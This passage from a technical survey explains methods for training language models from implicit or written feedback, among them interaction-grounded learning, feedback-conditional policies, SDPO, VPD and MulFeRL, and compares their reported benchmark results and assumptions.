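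With clean feedback, this method reached 81.6% accuracy, about the same as the 2021 method, and it did better than that method when some of the feedback was corrupted. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when the decoder could also use the context and action. The extra inputs let a decoder do well on the objective without finding the reward.

### Feedback that also depends on the action

When a computer shows a person its guess at a number, the person's brain activity reflects both the number and their reaction to it. The 2021 method can fail badly when feedback mixes the two like this. Suppose the feedback on a guessed digit is the same digit if the guess is wrong and the next digit if it is right, with 0 following 9. Under a perfect policy, all ten feedback digits appear equally often, as they do under random guessing, so the method's objective is zero with any decoder. A policy that always guesses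 1 scores 0.8 on the same objective with a decoder that counts the feedback "1" as success.

The 2022 method learns a separate decoder for each action. It looks for one function of the context and one of the feedback that vary together as strongly as possible over the rounds with that action. Once the action is fixed, only the reward connects the context with the feedback, so two functions that vary together must both track the reward or its opposite. To correct for the second case, the method reverses any decoder whose average output under a baseline policy is above one half. This works only if each action, chosen without regard to context, fails more often than it succeeds.

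In a simulated brain-imaging task with three possible numbers, the method was 89.1% accurate at the lowest noise level and 64.3% at the highest, while the 2021 method stayed near chance. But the new method needs a lot of data. Across 271 classification datasets, it averaged 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that had access to the rewards. On the 83 largest datasets, the averages were closer, at 50.1% and 58.4%.

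### Feedback that depends on the reader

One reader may write "interesting" as praise and another as a polite dismissal. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, allow for this by assuming that a given user reacts to every action of equal reward in the same way, though users may differ. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, developed the first algorithm with a regret guarantee for this case. It has four steps:

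1. Choose actions at random, with equal probability, for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Train a model to predict, from the context and the feedback, which action the learner took.
3. Turn the predicted probability of the action actually taken into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Train a policy on these scores.

The second step works because feedback can reveal the action only through the reward. Let $f(x,a)$ be the average reward of action $a$. If the context and feedback together determine the reward exactly, as the theory assumes, the probability that the learner took action $a$ is

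$$\frac{f(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}f(x,a')}\ \text{ if } r=1,\qquad \frac{1-f(x,a)}{K-\sum_{a'}f(x,a')}\ \text{ if } r=0.$$

For the five summaries, with "zim" as approval, the calculation gives:

| Summary shown | Probability after "zim" | Probability after "tol" | Score after "zim" | Score after "tol" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the motive | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one of the others | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

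A complaint leaves four likely candidate summaries, whereas approval indicates only one. The score is 0 for probabilities below 0.48, rises linearly to 1 at 0.69, and stays at 1 above that. With a single cut-off, which would be simpler, a small error in a prediction near it could change the score from 0 to 1.

The motive summary's score averages 0.9, its true reward. The other summaries' scores average 0 instead of their true reward of 0.1, because the method ignores their occasional successes. The learned score is still enough to find the best action, since it is right on average for that action and never too high for the rest, but the underestimates mean it is not quite a constrained scorer.

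The algorithm breaks the symmetry by assuming that success is rare. In every context, the average rewards of the $K$ actions must add up to less than $K/2$, and the best action must be clearly better than the others. The rewards here add up to 1.3 if "zim" means approval and to 3.7 if it is a complaint, so only the first reading fits the assumption. With four good summaries and one bad one, the learner would mistake complaints about the bad one for praise.

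Regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for a known constrained scorer, because the learner spends many early rounds on random actions. One version of the learner then commits to a fixed policy, while the other keeps exploring but chooses actions less often the worse they look.

The main experiment again used MNIST, with 60,000 rounds. A right guess produced an image of the next digit and a wrong guess an image of the previous one, so a 5 meant success after a picture of a 4 and failure after a picture of a 6. The version that keeps exploring reached 90.3% accuracy on new images, and the other reached 75.9%. The gradual score gained only 0.9 and 3.3 points over a single cut-off, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a clear improvement, although results varied by about four points between the four runs.

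Another experiment used written feedback. For each of 20,000 questions, the learner chose one of five answers, one from a strong language model and four from a weak one, and another model replied as a satisfied or dissatisfied user. The learner's true reward rose during training. But the action predictor was a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already encoded some information about how satisfied people write. The experiment did not include the obvious baseline of asking a language model whether the user sounded satisfied.

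Even when success is rare, two reward levels may be too few, because users can be indifferent as well as satisfied or dissatisfied. Maghakian and colleagues found that, on data from an image recommendation service, a decoder with two reward levels increased dislikes by about 34% over a hand-designed reward. Users ignore most images, so strong dislike is as rare as strong approval, and the decoder confused the two. When the researchers added a third level for dissatisfaction and treated the dislike button as definitely negative, there was no longer a clear increase in dislikes. They consider learning the reward intractable if feedback can depend arbitrarily on the context and the action.

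### Several steps before any feedback

An assistant may ask a question and call a tool before the user reacts to the final result. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such sequences. The learner first learns how to reach each possible final state, then tries random last actions there and trains the action predictor.

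In some final states, every action is equally good or bad. Feedback there contains no information about the action, so the predictor gives all actions the same probability, and the learner cannot tell a state where every action succeeds from one where every action fails. A developer has to supply the value of these states, for instance 0 for a conversation that can end only in "I don't know". The extra exploration raises the regret bound to order $T^{3/4}$.

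In a synthetic test where the context could reverse the meaning of the feedback, the learner's average reward approached 0.7 out of a possible 0.729. On two-turn booking dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1, although a language model had written the incorrect options.

### Other ways to tell good from bad

In RLHF, the preference label shows which response should score higher. If a reward model gives the reader's choice a probability of 69%, reversing the sign of every score would lower that to 31%, so the reversed scores fit the data worse. Comparisons still leave the scores for each prompt known only up to an added constant, whereas interaction-grounded learning (IGL) fixes the zero point by assuming that rewards are 0 or 1.

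A few labels could also replace the rarity assumption in IGL. One reliable label would be enough under the 2021 assumption. If feedback depends on the user, a label from one user helps with another only if the learner can tell that both give feedback in the same way. For language models, labels look safer than assuming that good responses are rare, because a capable model may write mostly good responses, so that complaints are rare instead.

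Other methods assume from the start which feedback indicates a good response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains reward models on actions such as copying a response. It assumes that users copy only responses they like. The remaining difficulty is that many users who like a response don't copy it.

A prompted language model can classify "it overlooks the main character's motivation" as a complaint because of its training. It can do this without data from random actions, and even when good responses are common, so it is the more practical scorer for ordinary written feedback. IGL works better for gestures, brain signals and private habits of expression, where general knowledge of language is missing or misleading. A developer could combine the two by learning the decoder from interaction and using a language model only to choose between that decoder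 and the same decoder with its rewards reversed.

### What the decoder discards

Xu and colleagues object that IGL extracts a reward from rich feedback and "treats remaining components as distractions". The criticism is fair for the farm summary, because a decoder would turn the complaint about the missing motive into a reward of 0 and lose the advice.

Detailed criticism can mislead the 2024 algorithm. If each of the four weaker summaries has a different fault and the reader names it, a flexible predictor could identify the summary from the complaint almost with certainty, and the algorithm would score that complaint as 1. The theory excludes this case by assuming that complaints do not depend on the action. The 2022 method can handle it because each action has its own decoder, but only if all readers express themselves in the same way.

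The objection can be answered when nobody knows what the feedback means, because a hypothesis verifier then has no advantage over a decoder in learning which replies are praise. The two readings of "zim" are two hypotheses that fit every reply equally well, so a verifier that measures only fit gives them the same loss, even though they disagree by 0.8 about the value of every summary. Xu and colleagues treat IGL as a special case of their framework, classify its feedback as discriminative, and point out that their learner need not identify the true decoder. But the feedback becomes discriminative only after a label, knowledge of the language or an assumption about rarity has ruled out one of the readings. The verifier gains an advantage once the learner understands the feedback well enough to use the advice in it.

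Using the content of real users' feedback does not always improve a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took feedback from logs of real conversations and tested whether using its content, and not only whether it was positive or negative, led to better models. Using the content helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer and more complex ones of WildBench.

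## Training on written feedback instead of a single score

In theory, more informative feedback can greatly shorten a search. It is harder to tell whether it helps when training changes a model's weights, because methods that use written feedback usually differ from their baselines in other ways. Suppose one policy trains only on a score for each of its farm summaries, and a second also gets the reader's written complaint. The second may improve more because the complaint mentions the missing motive. It may also have a training signal that shows which words were wrong, whereas a single score raises or lowers the probability of the whole summary. Or the policy may use the complaint to revise its summary, which gives it a second attempt.

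The usual baseline is GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, which provides no training signal when every response in a group fails. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model earned no reward on 83% of its attempts at simple programming problems. Many failed programs produce an error message, which this baseline does not use.

### Conditioning on praise

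Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback in the prompt. The model writes a response $y$, a critic comments on it, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o),$$

where $o$ is the comment. A summary that drew a complaint becomes an example of how to write a summary that draws that complaint. After training, the user places praise before the prompt, and the model writes the kind of response that tends to earn it. Luo and colleagues call this a *feedback-conditional policy*.

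Let $p(o\mid x,y)$ be the probability that response $y$ draws feedback $o$. If the responses come from the reference model, Bayes' rule gives the policy that fits unlimited data best:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y')}.$$

Now take the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=1$ and use $r(x,y)=\log p(o^+\mid x,y)$ as the score, where $o^+$ is the desired praise. Its exact solution multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r)$, which is $p(o^+\mid x,y)$, and rescales them. The result is the same policy. Conditioning on praise therefore maximises

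$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p(o^+\mid x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

so it is equivalent to training on one particular score.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two summaries, which draw praise with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first summary given praise is $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. The objective is −0.69 for a policy that writes the first summary with this probability, and −0.92 for both the reference model and a policy that always writes the first summary.

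The equivalent scores are $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$ and $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$. A constrained scorer that gives 1 for praise and 0 otherwise would average 0.8 and 0.2. Both sets of scores rank the first summary higher, but training on the constrained scores with $\beta=1$ would raise its probability only to 65%.

Luo and colleagues add an online stage, in which the model writes new responses conditioned on praise, receives new comments and trains on them. If the model fit the data exactly, each round would again multiply the odds of the better summary by four, raising its probability from 80% to 94% and then to 98.5%. This has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to 1/2 and then 1/3.

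The equivalence applies to one chosen comment. Unlike a policy trained on one score, a feedback-conditional policy lets the user change its behavior after training by choosing a different comment. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the trained model was right 68.5% of the time when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on harsh criticism. A comment that mentioned code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%.

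### The same critic, with and without its words

The main experiment is an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of training signal. GPT-5-nano wrote a review and a score for each response in the same output. The feedback-conditional policy was trained on the reviews, while GRPO used the scores, and both started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
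| None (starting model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method beat the best score-based method by 0.3 points on each set of tests. That margin amounts to a tie, because changing the number of responses collected between updates moved the full method's mathematics result by 3.4 points. Keeping the text of the review made the policy easier to steer but no more accurate.

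The method also relied on scores more than the paper's title suggests. For the first stage, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, and for the online stage, they used GPT-5-nano's scores to find the praise. When that praise mentioned conciseness, responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

### A teacher that has read the feedback

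A feedback-conditional policy learns from whole responses and gets no direct signal about which words drew the complaint. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, address this with a method called SDPO. After an attempt, they give the same model the question and the feedback, with an instruction to solve the question correctly. This informed copy, the "self-teacher", does not write a new answer. The training program computes the probabilities it would have assigned at each point of the original attempt, and moves the policy towards them:

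$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<t})\big).$$

The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. In effect, each possible next token $v$ gets its own advantage,

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,o,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher gave a lower probability to only a few tokens, where the code sets the end of the range. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, that token's advantage is −2.2. GRPO would have penalised every token in the function equally.

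Adding up these advantages over the tokens of a response gives $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show that if the teacher behaves like a Bayesian posterior, this total is

$$\log\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}.$$

The feedback-conditional policy's score is based on the probability in the numerator, and the denominator does not depend on the response. SDPO can therefore be read as dividing a similar score among the tokens. This reading fits poorly when the feedback is a complaint. Bayes' rule would then favour responses that deserve the complaint, but SDPO's teacher favours responses that avoid it, because its prompt asks for a correct solution.

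### How much the error messages add

The main test of SDPO used 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. GRPO used only whether each program passed its tests, while SDPO also used error messages and correct programs from the same group of attempts. SDPO needs no extra attempts and only a little more compute, so its lead must come from the feedback, the denser credit assignment, or both.

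Hübotter and colleagues separated the two by averaging the token advantages into one number per response. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO. A single score can therefore keep part of the benefit of written feedback, as long as the scorer is given the feedback. This score is a function of the action and its feedback, like $g(a,o)$, but its average need not equal the reward.

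They also varied what the teacher read:

| Teacher's extra information | Policy's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the same group, if there was one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

The policy wrote the correct programs itself, so they were also available to GRPO. Adding error messages to these programs raised accuracy by 5.7 points, the best estimate here of how much the content of the feedback contributed. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although GRPO's 41.2% accuracy comes from a slightly longer run.

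The science questions and tool-use tasks had no written feedback, and the teacher saw only a correct response from the same group. With equal training time, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Both methods had the same responses and verdicts, so this gain must come from how SDPO used them. GRPO did better on biology with both models tested.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that, for the coding result, SDPO was trained and evaluated on the same 131 questions, with half of the tests hidden during training. The result therefore shows how well the policy learned those questions, but not whether it got better at new ones.

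Training on a single question can be useful in itself. Hübotter and colleagues trained separately on each of nine very hard programming questions until the policy found a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO succeeded in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The conversation received the same kind of feedback as SDPO but, like HELiX, used it without changing the model's weights. It had to drop the oldest feedback when the prompt was full.

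Having a second attempt cannot explain this result, because the initial self-teacher solved almost all of these questions less than 1% of the time. GRPO would have learned nothing until its first success. This is the clearest example here of written feedback helping where a pass-or-fail reward cannot, though nine questions is a small sample.

### Learning from revisions and predicting critiques

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the policy answer a prompt, receive a critique and revise its answer. The goal is to improve the first answer, since users will usually not supply a critique.

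The first method trains the policy to write the revision directly from the original prompt. A revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and all the revisions do, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. If the revisions were compared only with one another, each would get an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

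The second method applies GRPO to both attempts and adds a loss for predicting the critique:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}=-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,y).$$

The prompt here asks the model to criticise $y$. If we treat each setting of the model's weights as a hypothesis, the resulting loss is close to a verifier loss. Like the reward-model loss, it meets the unbiased-feedback condition once rescaled to a bounded range.

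The verifier of Xu and colleagues only has to detect a conflict, whereas this loss also penalises a model for predicting the right criticism in different words. More importantly, their learner can compute rewards from a hypothesis, but this method has no step that turns a predicted critique into a reward. The prediction affects the policy only because both use the same weights.

Training a model to predict written feedback may need to be combined with a reward. Luo and colleagues tested critique fine-tuning, which trains a model only to predict critiques. With the feedback from their own experiment, this method reduced average mathematics accuracy from 27.0% to 9.1%.

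Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table gives the quality of the first answer. A language model assigned the LitBench scores, which run from 1 to 10.

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
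| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Two-attempt GRPO is the fairer baseline because it also had critiques and revisions. On Binary Matrix it achieved most of the gain by itself. On the other two puzzles it was no better than one-attempt GRPO, but adding the prediction loss raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which a second attempt cannot explain. The gain in mathematics was much smaller, at four to six points.

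Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that only marked the answer as correct or incorrect. The policy trained on revisions then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content clearly helped. However, the critiques came from a model about 30 times larger than the policy. Some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, and feedback from ordinary users might help less.

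### Asking for feedback only when every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback only on prompts where all eight responses fail, which give GRPO no signal. GPT-4o describes the main mistake and suggests a fix, and the policy writes eight new responses with this advice in its context. If only some succeed, GRPO trains the policy on the new group. If all succeed, GRPO again has no signal, so a loss similar to DPO's trains the policy to favour the new successes over the previous failures. If all fail, the policy gets one more round of feedback, and the method skips the prompt if every response fails again.

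They trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and reran SDPO and the critique-prediction method with GPT-4o as the critic. The table gives average accuracy across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| Predicting critiques | 39.1% | 62.8% |
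| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

SDPO and critique prediction performed about as well as GRPO, even though they had written feedback and GRPO did not. Li, Li and colleagues may have tuned these two methods less carefully than their own, but the result suggests that the large gains on puzzles and repeated coding questions do not carry over easily to mathematics.

MulFeRL outperformed GRPO, which received no critiques, but MulFeRL also used more GPU time and could make 24 attempts at each of the hardest problems, compared with GRPO's eight attempts at every problem. Removing the feedback rounds brought MulFeRL back to GRPO's level, but this removed both the critiques and the extra attempts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the lead.

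Comparing critics gives better evidence about the effect of feedback. With critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, MulFeRL raised the Qwen3-4B policy to 61.3%, about the same as GRPO. The policy reached 65.6% with a frozen copy of its starting version as the critic, and 68.4% with GPT-4o. All three versions allowed the same number of extra rounds, so the seven-point gap between the weakest and strongest critics came from the quality of their feedback. The result with Qwen3-1.7B suggests that extra attempts help little without good feedback, though its bad feedback may have cancelled out their benefit.

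### Training the teacher too

SDPO's teacher gets no direct training in how to use feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, add this step. Their method, VPD, gives each response the score

$$\tilde r(x,y,o)=\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

where $q$ is the teacher that reads the feedback. One step trains the teacher to give correct responses higher scores than incorrect ones. The next steps move the policy towards the teacher's token probabilities, as in SDPO. The teacher step thus uses correctness labels to train a function that scores a response together with its feedback.

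On the LiveCodeBench questions, GRPO reached 45.6%, SDPO 47.3% and VPD 49.6%. SDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points here, compared with 7.6 in the original experiment. The strength of the GRPO baseline can therefore matter more than the difference between methods.

VPD also uses the correctness reward, which SDPO's loss leaves out. Three simpler ways of combining SDPO with this reward reached at most 47.5%, so access to the reward does not explain all of VPD's gain. VPD takes 30 to 55% longer to run than SDPO but needs no extra attempts.

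On science questions, the feedback was again a correct response from the same group. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO averaged 73.1%, SDPO 74.4% and VPD 77.2%. The same responses and verdicts were available to GRPO, so VPD's four-point lead comes from using them better, which takes some extra compute. VPD scored below GRPO both in mathematics and when training began from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Training the teacher delayed the collapse seen with SDPO in these two settings but did not prevent it.

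### Why self-distillation can damage reasoning

Kim and colleagues attribute the problem in mathematics to the extra information the teacher is given. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per response when it solved problems unaided, but only about nine times when its prompt included the full solution. A policy that copies this teacher learns to sound certain even though it will not have the solutions for new problems.

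SDPO with full solutions lowered the model's performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by about 40%, while GRPO raised its score from 54.7% to 56.0%. To test whether expressing less uncertainty could explain the drop, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. The drop with SDPO was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning that led to it. A critique that points out a mistake without giving the answer might therefore do less harm than a full solution, but these experiments did not test critiques.

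SDPO's training performance also depended on the number of problems. It quickly reached high training scores with much shorter responses when trained on up to 128 problems, which fits its success on 131 repeated coding questions. It fell behind GRPO with 512 problems, and it made the policy worse on new problems at every training set size tested.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, found a more basic failure with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. The self-teacher's score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. Policies trained on the token scores in five different ways reached 24.2 to 33.9% accuracy, while GRPO reached 64.2%. Using feedback on a different response to the same problem did not consistently make the score more accurate. The ranking test needs only a set of responses already marked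 right or wrong, so developers can run it before they train on such scores.
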